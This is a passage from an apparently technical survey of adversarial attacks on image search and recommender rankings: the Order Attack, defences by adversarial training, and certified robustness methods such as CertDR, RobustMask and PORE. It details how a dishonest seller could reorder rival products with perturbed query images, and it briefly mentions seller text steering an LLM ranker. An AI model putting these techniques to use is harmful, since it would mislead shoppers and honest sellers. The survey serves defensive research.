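This makes the fake-account results harder to interpret, because every target in the table was an obscure item. A method that recommends fewer obscure items of any kind would reduce the attacks' success even if it did nothing specific to counter false data. This effect can't fully explain the results, since APR did not reliably keep the targets out, and PamaCF and VAT also did better than older defences when attackers promoted popular items on Gowalla. But the studies of PamaCF and VAT measured accuracy and the targets' exposure, not how many honest sellers of obscure items lost their places in the recommendations.

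## Experiments on relative order: rearranging items without moving them far

Most of the attacks described so far try to lift a target into the top K. A seller whose product is already there may only want to move it past the product just above. Zhou and colleagues studied an attack of this kind, the Order Attack, in image search. The attacker chooses an order for several products near the top of the results and alters only the query picture, not the products' own pictures, to try to produce that order.

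### How a dishonest seller could use it

Zhou and colleagues describe a market in which product A sells best and B and C are less popular rivals. The attacker sets up a website that seems to promote A, but its pictures of A contain the calculated changes. When a shopper searches the shop with one of these pictures, the results show C first, then B, then A. C ranks above B because its maker paid the attacker more. All three products are reasonable matches for the picture, so the shopper sees nothing odd, and A's seller would find nothing wrong with A's listing.

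The attack affects only people who search with the attacker's pictures. Zhou and colleagues mention phishing and hijacked requests as ways to reach these people, but did not study either. Moving up one place can matter a lot. The mobile version of the Chinese shopping site Taobao typically showed four products per page at the time, the first an advertisement, so a product that rose from fourth to third among the unpaid results moved onto the first page.

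### A loss for the wrong order

The image search systems in these experiments turn each picture into a vector, called its embedding, and sort products by the distance f(q, c) between the query's embedding and the product's. A shorter distance means a higher place. If the attacker wants the order c₁, c₂, …, c_k and q̃ is the altered query, the loss is

L_order = Σ max(0, f(q̃, c_i) − f(q̃, c_j)), summed over all pairs with i < j.

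Only pairs in the wrong order add to the loss, each by the difference between its two items' distances from the query. Suppose A, B and C lie at distances 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62, and the attacker wants the order C, B, A. All three pairs are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.24. If a change to the query moves the distances to 0.58, 0.57 and 0.59, B now ranks above A, and the loss falls to 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

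An attacker with the model's weights can lower this loss by following its gradient. Zhou and colleagues took 24 steps, each changing the pixels' colour values by one level on a scale from 0 to 255. They kept every value within ε levels of the original, with ε set at 2, 4, 8 or 16. They describe changes of one or two levels as hardly perceptible and changes of 16 as relatively visible.

The order loss alone has an unwanted solution. The query can move so far from all the chosen products that they come out in the right order somewhere deep in the list. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term:

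L = L_order + ξ · Σ max(0, f(q̃, c) − f(q̃, x)),

where c runs over the chosen products and x over the whole catalogue. Anything that ranks above a chosen product adds a penalty, and ξ sets how much this counts.

The second term's effect is clear on Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 eBay photographs of about 23,000 products. With five chosen products and ε at 8, the attack without the term reached a Kendall's tau of 0.975 between the requested and returned orders, but the products' average position fell from 3rd to about 2,300th. With the term, tau was 0.476 and the average position was about 5th. Reordering the products is much harder when they must also stay where shoppers will see them.

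### Orders that no query can produce

Some orders are impossible however much the attacker changes the picture. Suppose three products have embeddings evenly spaced on a line, at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the query lies at (x, y). The squared distances are

- (x + 1)² + y² to the first product,
- x² + y² to the second,
- (x − 1)² + y² to the third.

To get the order first, third, second, the attacker needs the second product to be the farthest from the query. It is farther than the first only if x is below −½, and farther than the third only if x is above ½. No query meets both conditions, so the second product cannot come last. The other four of the six possible orders can occur.

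Three real embeddings will seldom lie exactly on a line, because each contains many numbers, but nearly straight arrangements also cause problems. If the second product moves from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), a query can put it last, but only from a point where y is below −4.95. That is about five times as far from the products as they are from their neighbours. Many other products would probably be closer to such a query, which would push the chosen three out of the visible results. The limit on pixel changes may also stop the attacker from moving the query that far.

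Because full success is sometimes impossible, Zhou and colleagues report the average tau instead of the share of attacks that produced the exact order.

### Results with access to the weights

Their other dataset was Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. In each of 10,000 trials per setting, they drew a random query, took its top 5, 10 or 25 results and chose a random order for the attack to produce. Without an attack, tau would average zero. In the table, position 1 is the top result.

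| Products reordered | ε | Average position before | Fashion-MNIST, tau | Fashion-MNIST, position after | Online Products, tau | Online Products, position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.286 | 5.5 | 0.396 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.599 | 14.4 | 0.481 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 16 | 5.5 | 0.399 | 18.4 | 0.398 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 16 | 13.0 | 0.149 | 20.4 | 0.200 | 26.4 |

A tau of 0.599 means that about 80% of pairs were in the requested order, compared with 50% by chance. Reaching this tau required the largest pixel changes, which a careful viewer might notice. It also pushed the five products down to an average of 14th place, where a shopper who looks only at the first screen might not see any of them. The results on the eBay photographs have a lower tau but are closer to what a seller would want, since the products stayed around fifth place.

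### Attacking from outside

An outsider who sees only the top of the list, without distances, cannot compute this loss. Zhou and colleagues replace it with short-range ranking correlation, which is the average score over all pairs of chosen products. A pair scores +1 if both products are visible and in the requested order, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the attacker again wants C, B, A:

| Chosen products among the visible results | C above B | C above A | B above A | Average |
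|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| C, A, B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| C, B (A missing) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

If all the chosen products are visible, the measure equals Kendall's tau. The penalty for missing products serves the same purpose as the second term in the white-box loss.

The measure has no gradient, so the attacker estimates one by submitting randomly altered copies of the picture and comparing their scores. Zhou and colleagues tried five search methods, and the two that estimated a gradient did best. In tests of one of these, SPSA, the attacker could make 1,000 queries, change the picture by up to four levels and see the top 50. For five products, the average score was 0.407 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.287 on the eBay photographs, compared with 0.412 and 0.448 for the white-box attack with changes of the same size. Losing access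 to the weights therefore barely weakened the attack on Fashion-MNIST, but reduced its effect by over a third on the eBay photographs.

In 1,000 trials with the same settings, the attack put the products in exactly the requested order 106 times on Fashion-MNIST and 66 times on the eBay photographs. Five products have 120 possible orders, so chance alone would produce the requested one about eight times.

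Larger changes to the picture can make the attack less effective. When the attacker could see only the top five eBay results, NES, the other gradient-estimating method, scored 0.185 with changes of two levels but only 0.030 with changes of 16. The larger changes moved the query so far that chosen products dropped out of the top five.

The altered pictures also failed to transfer between models. Zhou and colleagues made them on one network and tested them on others, and tau stayed between −0.014 and 0.020. The pictures failed even on a network of the same design trained from different random starting values. A surrogate model, which helps in many other black-box attacks, would therefore help little here. The attacker has to search on the live service, and would probably have to start again whenever the service retrained its model.

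### Tests on JD and Bing

JD SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese retailer JD, returns the 50 products most similar to a picture. Zhou and colleagues submitted a picture of traditional Han Chinese clothing and tried to change the order of the top five products from A, B, C, D, E to A, E, D, C, B. After 200 queries, which took about 170 seconds, the attack found a suitable change to the picture that altered no pixel value by more than one level. JD also returns similarity scores, but the attack did not use them.

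| Product | Similarity before | Similarity after | Order after, among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7132 | 0.6960 | 1 |
| B | 0.6336 | 0.5724 | 5 |
| C | 0.6079 | 0.5763 | 4 |
| D | 0.5726 | 0.5827 | 3 |
| E | 0.5700 | 0.5898 | 2 |

D and E started 0.0026 apart, so a tiny shift was enough to reverse them. A was far ahead of the rest, and the requested order kept it first. That made the demonstration easier, because changes of one level seldom moved the top product on JD. Changes of two levels could move it and usually kept the chosen products in the top 50, while changes of 16 levels pushed nearly all of them out.

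Zhou and colleagues averaged results over attacks that used random eBay pictures, random target orders and at most 100 queries each. On Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, the mean score was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. This means about 73%, 58% and 50% of pairs were in the requested order, so the attack on 25 products did no better than chance. On JD, the mean was 0.187 for ten products and 0.039 for 25. Changes of one level had little effect on Bing's results, possibly because Bing processes pictures differently before comparing them, so the attacks there used changes of up to eight levels.

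Individual results varied widely. With five products on Bing, scores ranged from −0.4 to a perfect 1. An attacker could publish only the pictures that worked, so the average understates the risk to the shop. These tests date from 2021, and both services may have changed their models since.

### Why longer lists resist

Five products form 10 pairs, 10 products form 45, and 25 products form 300. The attacker can reorder these pairs only by shifting a single query, so a shift that corrects one pair may reverse others. The top 25 results also cover a wider range of distances than the top five, so swapping the first and last takes a larger shift. All 25 must stay within the visible results.

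More queries would help only up to a point. With five products on Fashion-MNIST, the average SPSA score rose from 0.292 after 100 queries to 0.407 after 1,000, but only to 0.433 after 10,000. Longer lists may also include tied products, which the attack cannot reorder. In JD's results for a picture of a machine learning textbook, every product from 22nd to 50th place had the same similarity score.

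This resistance gives a shop limited comfort, because a seller rarely needs to control 25 places. Getting past one or two rivals is enough.

### Training against large shifts

Adversarial training for image ranking started before the Order Attack. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) first showed how easily an attacker could change absolute rank. On the eBay photographs, changing each pixel in a product's own picture by up to 1% of its range moved the product from the middle of the ranking to the top 0.1%.

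Image rankers of this type learn from triplets made up of a query picture, a matching picture and a non-matching one. The usual triplet loss is

max(0, β + d(query, match) − d(query, non-match)),

where d is the distance between embeddings and β is a margin. Zhou and colleagues tried training on the most harmful disturbances, as in ordinary adversarial training, but the loss diverged. They suspected that these examples were too hard. Their alternative starts from the fact that every attack has to shift an embedding. For each training picture, they find the disturbance that moves its embedding farthest in any direction, and train on the disturbed pictures in place of the originals.

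The defence made ordinary search worse. Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is a correct match, fell from 99.1% to 98.3% on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, from 88.8% to 79.6% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 63.1% to 46.4% on the eBay photographs. The defence only partly protected against promotion. The 1% change now moved an eBay product only to the top 7.5%, but a 6% change still moved it to the top 0.1%.

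In the Order Attack paper, Zhou and colleagues tested this defence against their new attack. The table gives tau for five products when the attacker has the target model's weights.

| ε | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, defended | Online Products, undefended | Online Products, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.098 | 0.396 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.412 | 0.176 | 0.448 | 0.306 |
| 8 | 0.548 | 0.271 | 0.476 | 0.381 |
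| 16 | 0.599 | 0.384 | 0.481 | 0.526 |

The defence roughly halved the effect of small changes, but the largest changes worked better on the defended eBay model than on the undefended one. The same happened with 10 and 25 products. The chosen products also stayed closer to the top. With five products and the largest changes, their average position was 4.2 on the defended eBay model and 5.1 on the undefended one. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 4.1 with the defence and 14.4 without it.

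Zhou and colleagues call the defence moderately effective and leave further analysis to future work. One possible explanation is that smaller shifts make it harder to push a product out of the top results, while two close neighbours need only a small shift to swap places. The attacker would then put less effort into keeping the products visible and more into ordering them.

The defence worked better against outsiders. With changes of 16 levels, 1,000 queries and 50 visible results, the score for five products fell from 0.490 to 0.179 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.303 to 0.069 on the eBay photographs. However, the score for 25 eBay products rose from 0.103 to 0.162.

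### Training that avoids collapse

Later defences tried to get more protection for the same loss of accuracy. The main obstacle was collapse, in which a network learns to put all pictures at nearly the same point, so distances no longer distinguish them. Training on very hard examples tends to cause collapse.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found another problem with the earlier defence. Its disturbances move embeddings in arbitrary directions, so they can turn a useful training example into one from which the network learns nothing. They replaced it with the anti-collapse triplet, which disturbs the matching and non-matching pictures so that their embeddings move towards each other, and the network then learns to separate them again.

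Suppose β is 0.2, and the match and non-match lie at distances 0.5 and 0.9 from the query. The ordinary triplet loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from this example. If the disturbance moves the distances to 0.68 and 0.72, the loss rises to 0.16. The loss cannot go much higher, because the disturbance stops when the two embeddings meet, where the loss is 0.2. This limit keeps the examples from becoming hard enough to cause collapse.

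Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, control the difficulty directly. They define a triplet's hardness as d(query, match) − d(query, non-match) and stop the disturbance once hardness reaches a target. The target is minus the recent training loss, but never below −0.2, so the training attacks get stronger as the network improves. The disturbance stops at −0.2, where the match is still clearly closer, when the loss is 0.2 or more, and continues to −0.05 when the loss has fallen to 0.05.

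They also add a term,

λ · max(0, d(query, disturbed query) − d(query, match)),

which penalises a disturbed query for moving farther from the original than the matching picture is. They mention attacks that change the order of pictures within one class as a reason for it. The term limits how far a query moves, but it never compares two matching pictures with each other, so it doesn't directly protect their order.

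Both studies measure protection with the Empirical Robustness Score, which averages the results of nine white-box attacks on a scale from 0 to 100. These attacks raise or lower chosen items, shift embeddings or replace the correct first result. None is meant to produce a particular order. The table uses changes of up to eight levels and adds results for CUB, a set of bird photographs. "First result kept" is the share of cases where the original first result stayed in the top four after an attack designed to remove it.

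| Training | Online Products: Recall@1 | Robustness score | First result kept | CUB: Recall@1 | Robustness score | First result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.9% | 4.0 | 0.0% | 53.9% | 3.8 | 0.0% |
| Largest shift (2020) | 46.0% | 31.7 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 5.3 | 0.0% |
| Anti-collapse triplet (2021) | 47.5% | 50.8 | 15.3% | 27.5% | 33.9 | 1.0% |
| Controlled hardness with the added term (2022) | 46.8% | 61.6 | 45.6% | 34.9% | 36.0 | 2.9% |

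On the eBay photographs, the newer methods gave much more protection than the 2020 defence, with about the same loss of accuracy. All three still lowered Recall@1 by around 16 percentage points. The added term contributed little on these photographs, since the score was 61.8 without it.

Zhou and colleagues expect a model with a high score to resist a wide range of attacks, including unknown ones. The Order Attack results give reason to doubt that this includes attacks on order, because the 2020 defence raised the score on the eBay photographs from 4.0 to 31.7 but made the largest order attacks more successful. The last column for each dataset shows that even the best method kept one item anywhere in the top four for fewer than half of the eBay queries and hardly any of the bird queries, although this is easier than keeping four items in order.

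*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* argues that controlling hardness avoids collapse only by weakening the attacks used in training, which leaves the model less protected.

### Newer defences and the measures they use

More recent work starts from large pretrained image models, which lose less accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) studied systems that work out where a camera is by finding similar photographs with known locations. As in the Order Attack, the attacker alters the query. With changes of one level, two leading models put a correct photograph first for at most 0.2% of queries.

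Their defence keeps the model's original loss on clean pictures and adds two terms. One holds the embedding of the disturbed query close to where the original model put the clean one. The other works on rank. It takes the correct photograph farthest from the query and estimates its rank among the five nearest wrong ones as

1 + Σ σ((d(query, correct) − d(query, wrong)) / 0.05),

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the correct photograph lies at 0.50, a wrong one at 0.45 adds 0.73 and a wrong one at 0.60 adds 0.12. With the other three much farther away, the estimated rank is about 1.85. Training penalises values above roughly 1.5.

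Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a drop of at most five points in clean Recall@1 on their validation data. Within that limit, the defence raised Recall@1 under attack from zero to 47.3% on one model and 55.3% on the other, while ordinary adversarial training produced no usable model. But on test data that differed strongly from the training data, the defence lowered clean Recall@1 by up to 24 points.

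*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a similar improvement for adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures and text. Under attack, the comparison models' mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant pictures high in the list, fell close to zero. The adversarially trained versions scored much higher under attack but were slightly less accurate on clean pictures. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) offers a proof instead of a test, but it also concerns only whether the first result is correct.

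An order attack that rearranged only correct results would not change Recall@1, mean average precision or the quality measures discussed at the start. Such an attack would be harmless to a robot, which needs only one photograph of the right place, but not to competing sellers.

Of the text defences described earlier, the ListMLE version of PIAT comes closest to protecting order, but its tests did not measure whether the unedited documents kept their order. Short-range ranking correlation would be an easy way to measure this, since it needs only the visible results and a requested order. It could also be used to check whether a seller's text makes an LLM ranker rearrange rival products.

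## What can be proved about a ranked list under attack

Unlike the tests described so far, certificates also cover attacks nobody has tried. CertDR and RobustMask provide certificates for search engines whose documents an attacker can edit, and PORE provides one for recommenders attacked with fake users. All three use randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many randomly altered copies of its input.

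### Why averaging makes a proof possible

A neural ranker's score for a document can jump when a single word changes. The average score over randomly altered copies of the document is steadier, because the original and edited versions produce many of the same copies. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two versions share 95% of their copies, the edit can raise the average by at most 0.05, because only the other 5% can have new scores.

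Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of the network beyond the range of its scores. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as a way to certify the average of any bounded function, whatever the model.

The method was first developed for classifiers that return one label. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to the k most likely labels. They add random noise to an image many times and return the k labels that the classifier chooses most often. For k = 1, the top label cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is shorter than

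(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of noisy copies that get the first and second labels, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the limit is 0.42.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correct label was certified to be the first choice for 46.6% of images, among the first three for 57.8%, and among the first five for 62.8%, against changes of length up to 0.5. The percentages rise because it is easier to keep a label in a longer list. The theorem treats that list as an unordered set.

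### CertDR: averaging over synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced CertDR, which applies randomised smoothing to search. Largely the same team developed PRADA, the synonym attack. In CertDR's main setting, the attacker may replace every word in a document, but only with synonyms from a fixed table that the defender also has.

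CertDR replaces each word at random with one of a small set of similar words, which may include the word itself. It scores many such copies and ranks documents by their average score. If an attacker swaps "useful" for "helpful", CertDR draws from the set for "helpful" instead, but the two sets share many words. Let a₁, a₂, …, a_M be the smallest share that each word's set has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. No permitted edit can then raise the document's average score by more than

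b(d) = 1 − a₁ × a₂ × … × a_M.

For example, five replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95 give a bound of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. The bound grows with length. If all 58 words of an average MS MARCO passage had overlaps of 0.99, the bound would be 0.44. The web documents in the other test collection average 1,129 words, and at that length even overlaps of 0.999 for every word would give a bound of 0.68. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and don't increase the bound.

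CertDR certifies the top K if

(average score at position K) − (average score at position K + 1) > the largest b(d) below position K.

If the two scores are 0.70 and 0.40 and the largest bound is 0.25, no lower-ranked document can enter the top K, even if all their owners edit at once. The proof assumes that nobody edits the documents already in the top K, because Wu and colleagues see no reason for an attacker to do so.

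This test is stricter than necessary because it combines the best score below the cutoff with the largest bound below the cutoff, even when they belong to different documents. Suppose position K scores 0.70, the next document scores 0.50 with a bound of 0.10, and one near the bottom scores 0.05 with a bound of 0.40. Neither document can score above 0.60, but the test fails because the gap of 0.20 is smaller than 0.40. Checking each document separately would certify this list, but this requires computing an average score for every document.

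Wu and colleagues prove that, for any average score, some ranker has a worst edit that reaches the bound b(d) exactly. A smaller bound therefore requires information about the particular ranker or tighter limits on the attacker.

CertDR estimates each average from 1,000 random copies. For 95% confidence in a certificate, it allows for an error of 0.086 in the gap between the two scores. This matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, which gives 0.043 for each score. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so 100,000 copies would reduce the error in the gap to about 0.009.

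### How often CertDR succeeds

Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries on each collection, with 100 candidates per query. The table gives the share of queries for which CertDR certified the top K.

| K | Documents, BM25 | Documents, BERT | Passages, BM25 | Passages, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 15.0% |
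| 10 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

At K = 10, the BERT figures amount to 6 of the 200 document queries and 19 of the 200 passage queries. CertDR could not rule out an attack on the remaining lists, but they may still be hard to attack.

BERT's results for passages doubled when K rose from 4 to 5. Wu and colleagues investigated and found that lower-ranked passages could not easily reach the top five, but the fifth passage could easily move into the top four. In such a list, an attacker can reorder the top five more easily than add a new passage to it.

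Smoothing also made the ranking worse. On the document collection, MRR over the top ten fell from 0.4428 to 0.3635 when Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on randomly altered documents, and to 0.2259 when they did not.

They then ran PRADA against the lists that CertDR had certified, at K = 10 for documents and K = 5 for passages. 40.0% of the edited documents and 57.4% of the edited passages still rose by at least one place. The certificate allows any movement below the cutoff, so these rises don't contradict it. Without a defence, 96.7% of the documents and 91.4% of the passages rose, but those figures cover all queries, while CertDR's cover only the certified ones, which would be about six queries for documents.

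### RobustMask: hiding words

A real attacker doesn't have to stick to the defender's synonym table, and *RobustMask*, published in December 2025, doesn't assume that they will. It adapts a method for classifiers by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, who hide random words in copies of a text and take a vote among the classifier's predictions for those copies. They certified over half of the texts in a news collection against any change to five words.

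RobustMask hides a fixed share of the words in the documents at positions K and K + 1. A BERT-based model judges which of the two is more relevant in each of many such copies, and the majority decides. The certificate works with the average score over the copies. If a document has T words, of which k stay visible, and the attacker changes R of them, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

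Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of T. In all other copies, the edit is hidden and the score stays the same. The average can therefore rise by at most β·Δ, where β is the average score of the edited document in the copies that show a change. An attacker might choose words that score very highly, so the only safe value for β without further information is 1.

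For a 58-word passage and β = 1, this gives the following limits on the rise:

| Words hidden | 1 word changed | 2 words changed | 5 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves less text for ranking. *RobustMask* reports that its method certifies fewer queries as it hides more words, but those guarantees hold against larger edits.

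However, the theorem printed in *RobustMask* contains an error. Its proof counts the probability of each copy twice, which multiplies the bound by 1/C(T, k), the chance of drawing one particular set of visible words. This makes the bound almost zero for a text of ordinary length. Zeng and colleagues' theorem has no such factor. A counterexample is a five-word text with three words visible at a time, and a ranker that gives 1 to any copy containing "best" and 0 to all others. Changing one word to "best" raises the average score from 0 to 0.6, because six of the ten possible copies show that word. The correct bound is also 0.6, but the printed one is at most 0.06.

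Another weakness is that RobustMask estimates β from copies of the original document, although the bound depends on the words an attacker would insert.

*RobustMask* reports that it certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Even without the error, these figures would not be comparable, because the two methods allow different edits. CertDR lets the attacker change every word, but only to a listed synonym, while RobustMask allows any replacement for a limited number of words. The paper doesn't state how many changed words the 58% figure allows, so it could include certificates against a single changed word.

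The paper also reports certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their words, or 17 words in a 58-word passage. With 90% of the text hidden and β at 1, the score could rise by 0.89, so a certificate would need a very large gap between the scores at positions 10 and 11. These results need recalculating with the corrected bound.

*RobustMask*'s tests against actual attacks don't depend on the theorem. The paper reports that PRADA's success rate fell from 57.4% to 16.7%, but the 57.4% is CertDR's result for passages, not the rate without a defence, and the 16.7% does not appear in the detailed results. In the paper's top-ten tests on the TREC 2019 queries, PRADA succeeded in 78.6% of cases against ordinary BERT. With RobustMask, the rate was 38.1%, 33.3% and 23.8% when it hid 30%, 60% and 90% of the words, respectively. Adversarial training on examples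 from another attack, PAT, reduced the rate for ordinary BERT to 31.0%.

RobustMask also lost little accuracy. On MS MARCO passages, its MRR over the top ten was 0.341 with 60% of words hidden, compared with 0.343 for the same ranker without smoothing and 0.319 for CertDR. It looks like a useful practical defence, but its certificate is unreliable as published.

### PORE: training on samples of users

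A certificate against fake profiles has to cover the whole training process. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this by training many recommenders, each on a random sample of users. If few users are fake, many samples contain none of them, so the recommenders trained on those samples behave exactly as they would without an attack.

In the main tests, each recommender picks one item for each user in its sample, and PORE shows each user the ten items picked most often for them. PORE guarantees that at least r of a user's original ten items stay in the list if there are at most e fake users. The guarantee holds however the fake users rate items, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

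To leave fewer than r original items in the ten-item list, the attacker must raise at least 11 − r other items above the r-th strongest original item. Each recommender has only one vote per user, so the attacker must divide the contaminated recommenders' votes among those items. Jia and colleagues' main technical advance is to use this fact. An earlier certificate for classifiers considers each item separately and gives much weaker guarantees when applied to recommenders.

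MovieLens-100K has 943 users, and PORE's default sample size is 200. With one fake user, 78.9% of the samples containing a given real user are clean, meaning they don't include the fake user. If the votes from clean samples are split evenly among nine original items, each item gets 8.8% of all votes. The attacker can split the other 21.1% between two new items, giving each 10.5%, so PORE cannot guarantee nine items. It can guarantee at most eight. Eight original items could each get 9.9%, and the attacker would have to split the contaminated votes among three new items, giving each 7.0%.

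The same calculation gives the best possible guarantee for larger attacks. Actual guarantees are lower if clean recommenders also vote for other items.

| Fake users | Clean samples | Most items PORE can guarantee out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 8 |
| 5 | 30.7% | 3 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 |
| 11 | 7.5% | 0 |

On MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, the guarantee disappears at 28 fake users when each sample contains 500 users. Xie and colleagues' poisoning attack used 60 fake users on the same dataset. Samples of about 230 users could allow some guarantee against 60 fake users, but Jia and colleagues note that smaller samples make the recommendations less accurate.

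PORE loses little or no accuracy when there is no attack. With BPR as the base method, PORE raised the share of recommended films that matched users' hidden choices from 35.0% to 35.2% on MovieLens-100K and from 32.4% to 36.3% on MovieLens-1M. These figures come from larger samples, of 300 and 1,000 users, which give weaker protection when there are many fake users. PORE's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since the default setting trains 100,000 recommenders.

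The guarantee is also designed for attacks that make recommendations worse in general. If eight of ten items are sure to stay, a seller promoting one product needs only one of the other two places. Jia and colleagues do not limit how many users could see a promoted item, and leave that to future work.

### A certified top three without a certified order

A list of four items illustrates the difference between membership and order. Suppose items A, B, C and D have smoothed scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20, and an edit can raise any one score by at most 0.25.

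| Pair | Gap | Is the order certain? |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.20 | No |
| B above C | 0.15 | No |
| A above C | 0.35 | Yes |
| C above D | 0.35 | Yes |

D can reach only 0.45, so membership of the top three is certified. But B's owner might raise B's score to 0.95 and pass A, and C's owner might raise C's to 0.80 and pass B. The bounds rule out only the orders with C above A, so three of the six possible orders of the top three remain.

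CertDR and RobustMask check only the boundary at position K, so neither would detect these two weak pairs. PORE counts the items that remain in the list, so its count would still be ten if the first item dropped to tenth. None of the three therefore protects a seller against losing first place to a rival.

A score-based certificate can cover order if it holds at every cutoff at once. If no lower-ranked item can enter the top one, the top two or the top three, all three items keep their places. With BERT, the lowest share of queries CertDR certified at any reported cutoff up to ten was 3.0% for documents and 7.5% for passages, so it can have certified the order of the whole top ten for at most those shares of queries. The true share may well be zero, because different queries can pass at different cutoffs.

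### How little room ten scores have

An argument that is not in any of the three papers suggests why order is so hard to certify. If K scores lie between 0 and 1, the K − 1 gaps between neighbours add up to at most 1. The smallest gap is therefore at most 1/(K − 1), or about 0.11 for ten items, and it is that large only when the scores are spread evenly over the whole range. The ten best answers to a query will usually have scores much closer together.

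CertDR already allows 0.086 for sampling error, which would leave only 0.025 for the effect of edits. At most two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.99 fit within that limit. More random copies would reduce the sampling error, but not the possible effect of an edit. If edits can add 0.25, at most three neighbouring pairs can have large enough gaps, however long the list is. Rescaling the scores doesn't raise this maximum, because widening one gap leaves less room for the others.

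The requirement is even stricter if one party controls both items in a pair. A seller with two products might lower one's score and raise the other's, so the gap must exceed the sum of their bounds. In the example, A's lead of 0.35 over C would no longer be enough, because the two edits together could shift the gap by 0.50. An altered query, as in the Order Attack, can also move both scores at once. CertDR assumes that the query is unaltered and leaves attacks on it to future work.

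Comparing items in pairs could help when their average scores are too close to separate. A ranker could count how often item A beats item B across random copies of both, instead of averaging each item's score. Average scores of 0.55 and 0.50 might be hard to separate, but a vote in which A wins in 95% of copies would clearly favour A. With an edit bound of 0.25, certifying that A ranks above B would require A to win more than 75% of the votes, or about 94% if one party could edit both documents. RobustMask already collects such votes between items on either side of a cutoff, but its certificate uses average scores.

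Votes raise a different problem because they can form a cycle. If three copies rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. To certify a list of ten, the ranker would therefore have to certify all 45 pairs, not just the nine neighbouring ones.

Each test has a small chance of being wrong. To keep the chance of any error among 45 tests below 5%, the usual method, the Bonferroni correction, allows each test only a 0.11% chance of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 2.3 times as many random copies for the same precision, which is practical. It is not yet known how often the votes between the best results for a query are one-sided enough to pass.

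### Later results on order

Before CertDR, *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) defined pairwise robustness by how small changes to documents affect which of two ranks higher. In 2022, Wu and colleagues named guaranteeing the order of the top K as future work, and no later method appears to guarantee the order of a whole list.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) comes closest, certifying that the first result stays first when an attacker alters the input to a system that matches images with texts. The candidate texts stay fixed, and the system scores each by the dot product of its vector with the input's vector, where all vectors have length 1. The proof includes a condition for keeping one text above another, namely that the altered input's vector stays close enough to the original input's vector.

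Two texts swap places when the input's vector crosses the plane on which they score equally. If their scores are 0.80 and 0.70 and their vectors are 0.5 apart, the input's vector can turn by 11.5 degrees before they swap. If their scores are 0.70 and 0.69 and the distance is the same, it can turn by only 1.1 degrees. Certifying every neighbouring pair would certify the whole order against changes to the input, but only up to the smallest angle among those pairs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* certifies only pairs that include the first result. It also assumes fixed candidates, so it doesn't cover sellers who edit their own listings.

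Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-Aware Retrieval Defense*, mask text in three ways to reduce the effect of any one word, and their analysis guarantees stable rankings by limiting how much scores can change. This limit preserves the order of two documents only if the gap between their scores is large enough, so near ties remain exposed. The theorem behind PIAT, the training method described earlier, does concern unchanged positions, but it bounds an average error over many documents and so guarantees little about any particular list.

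### Weaker guarantees that might be enough

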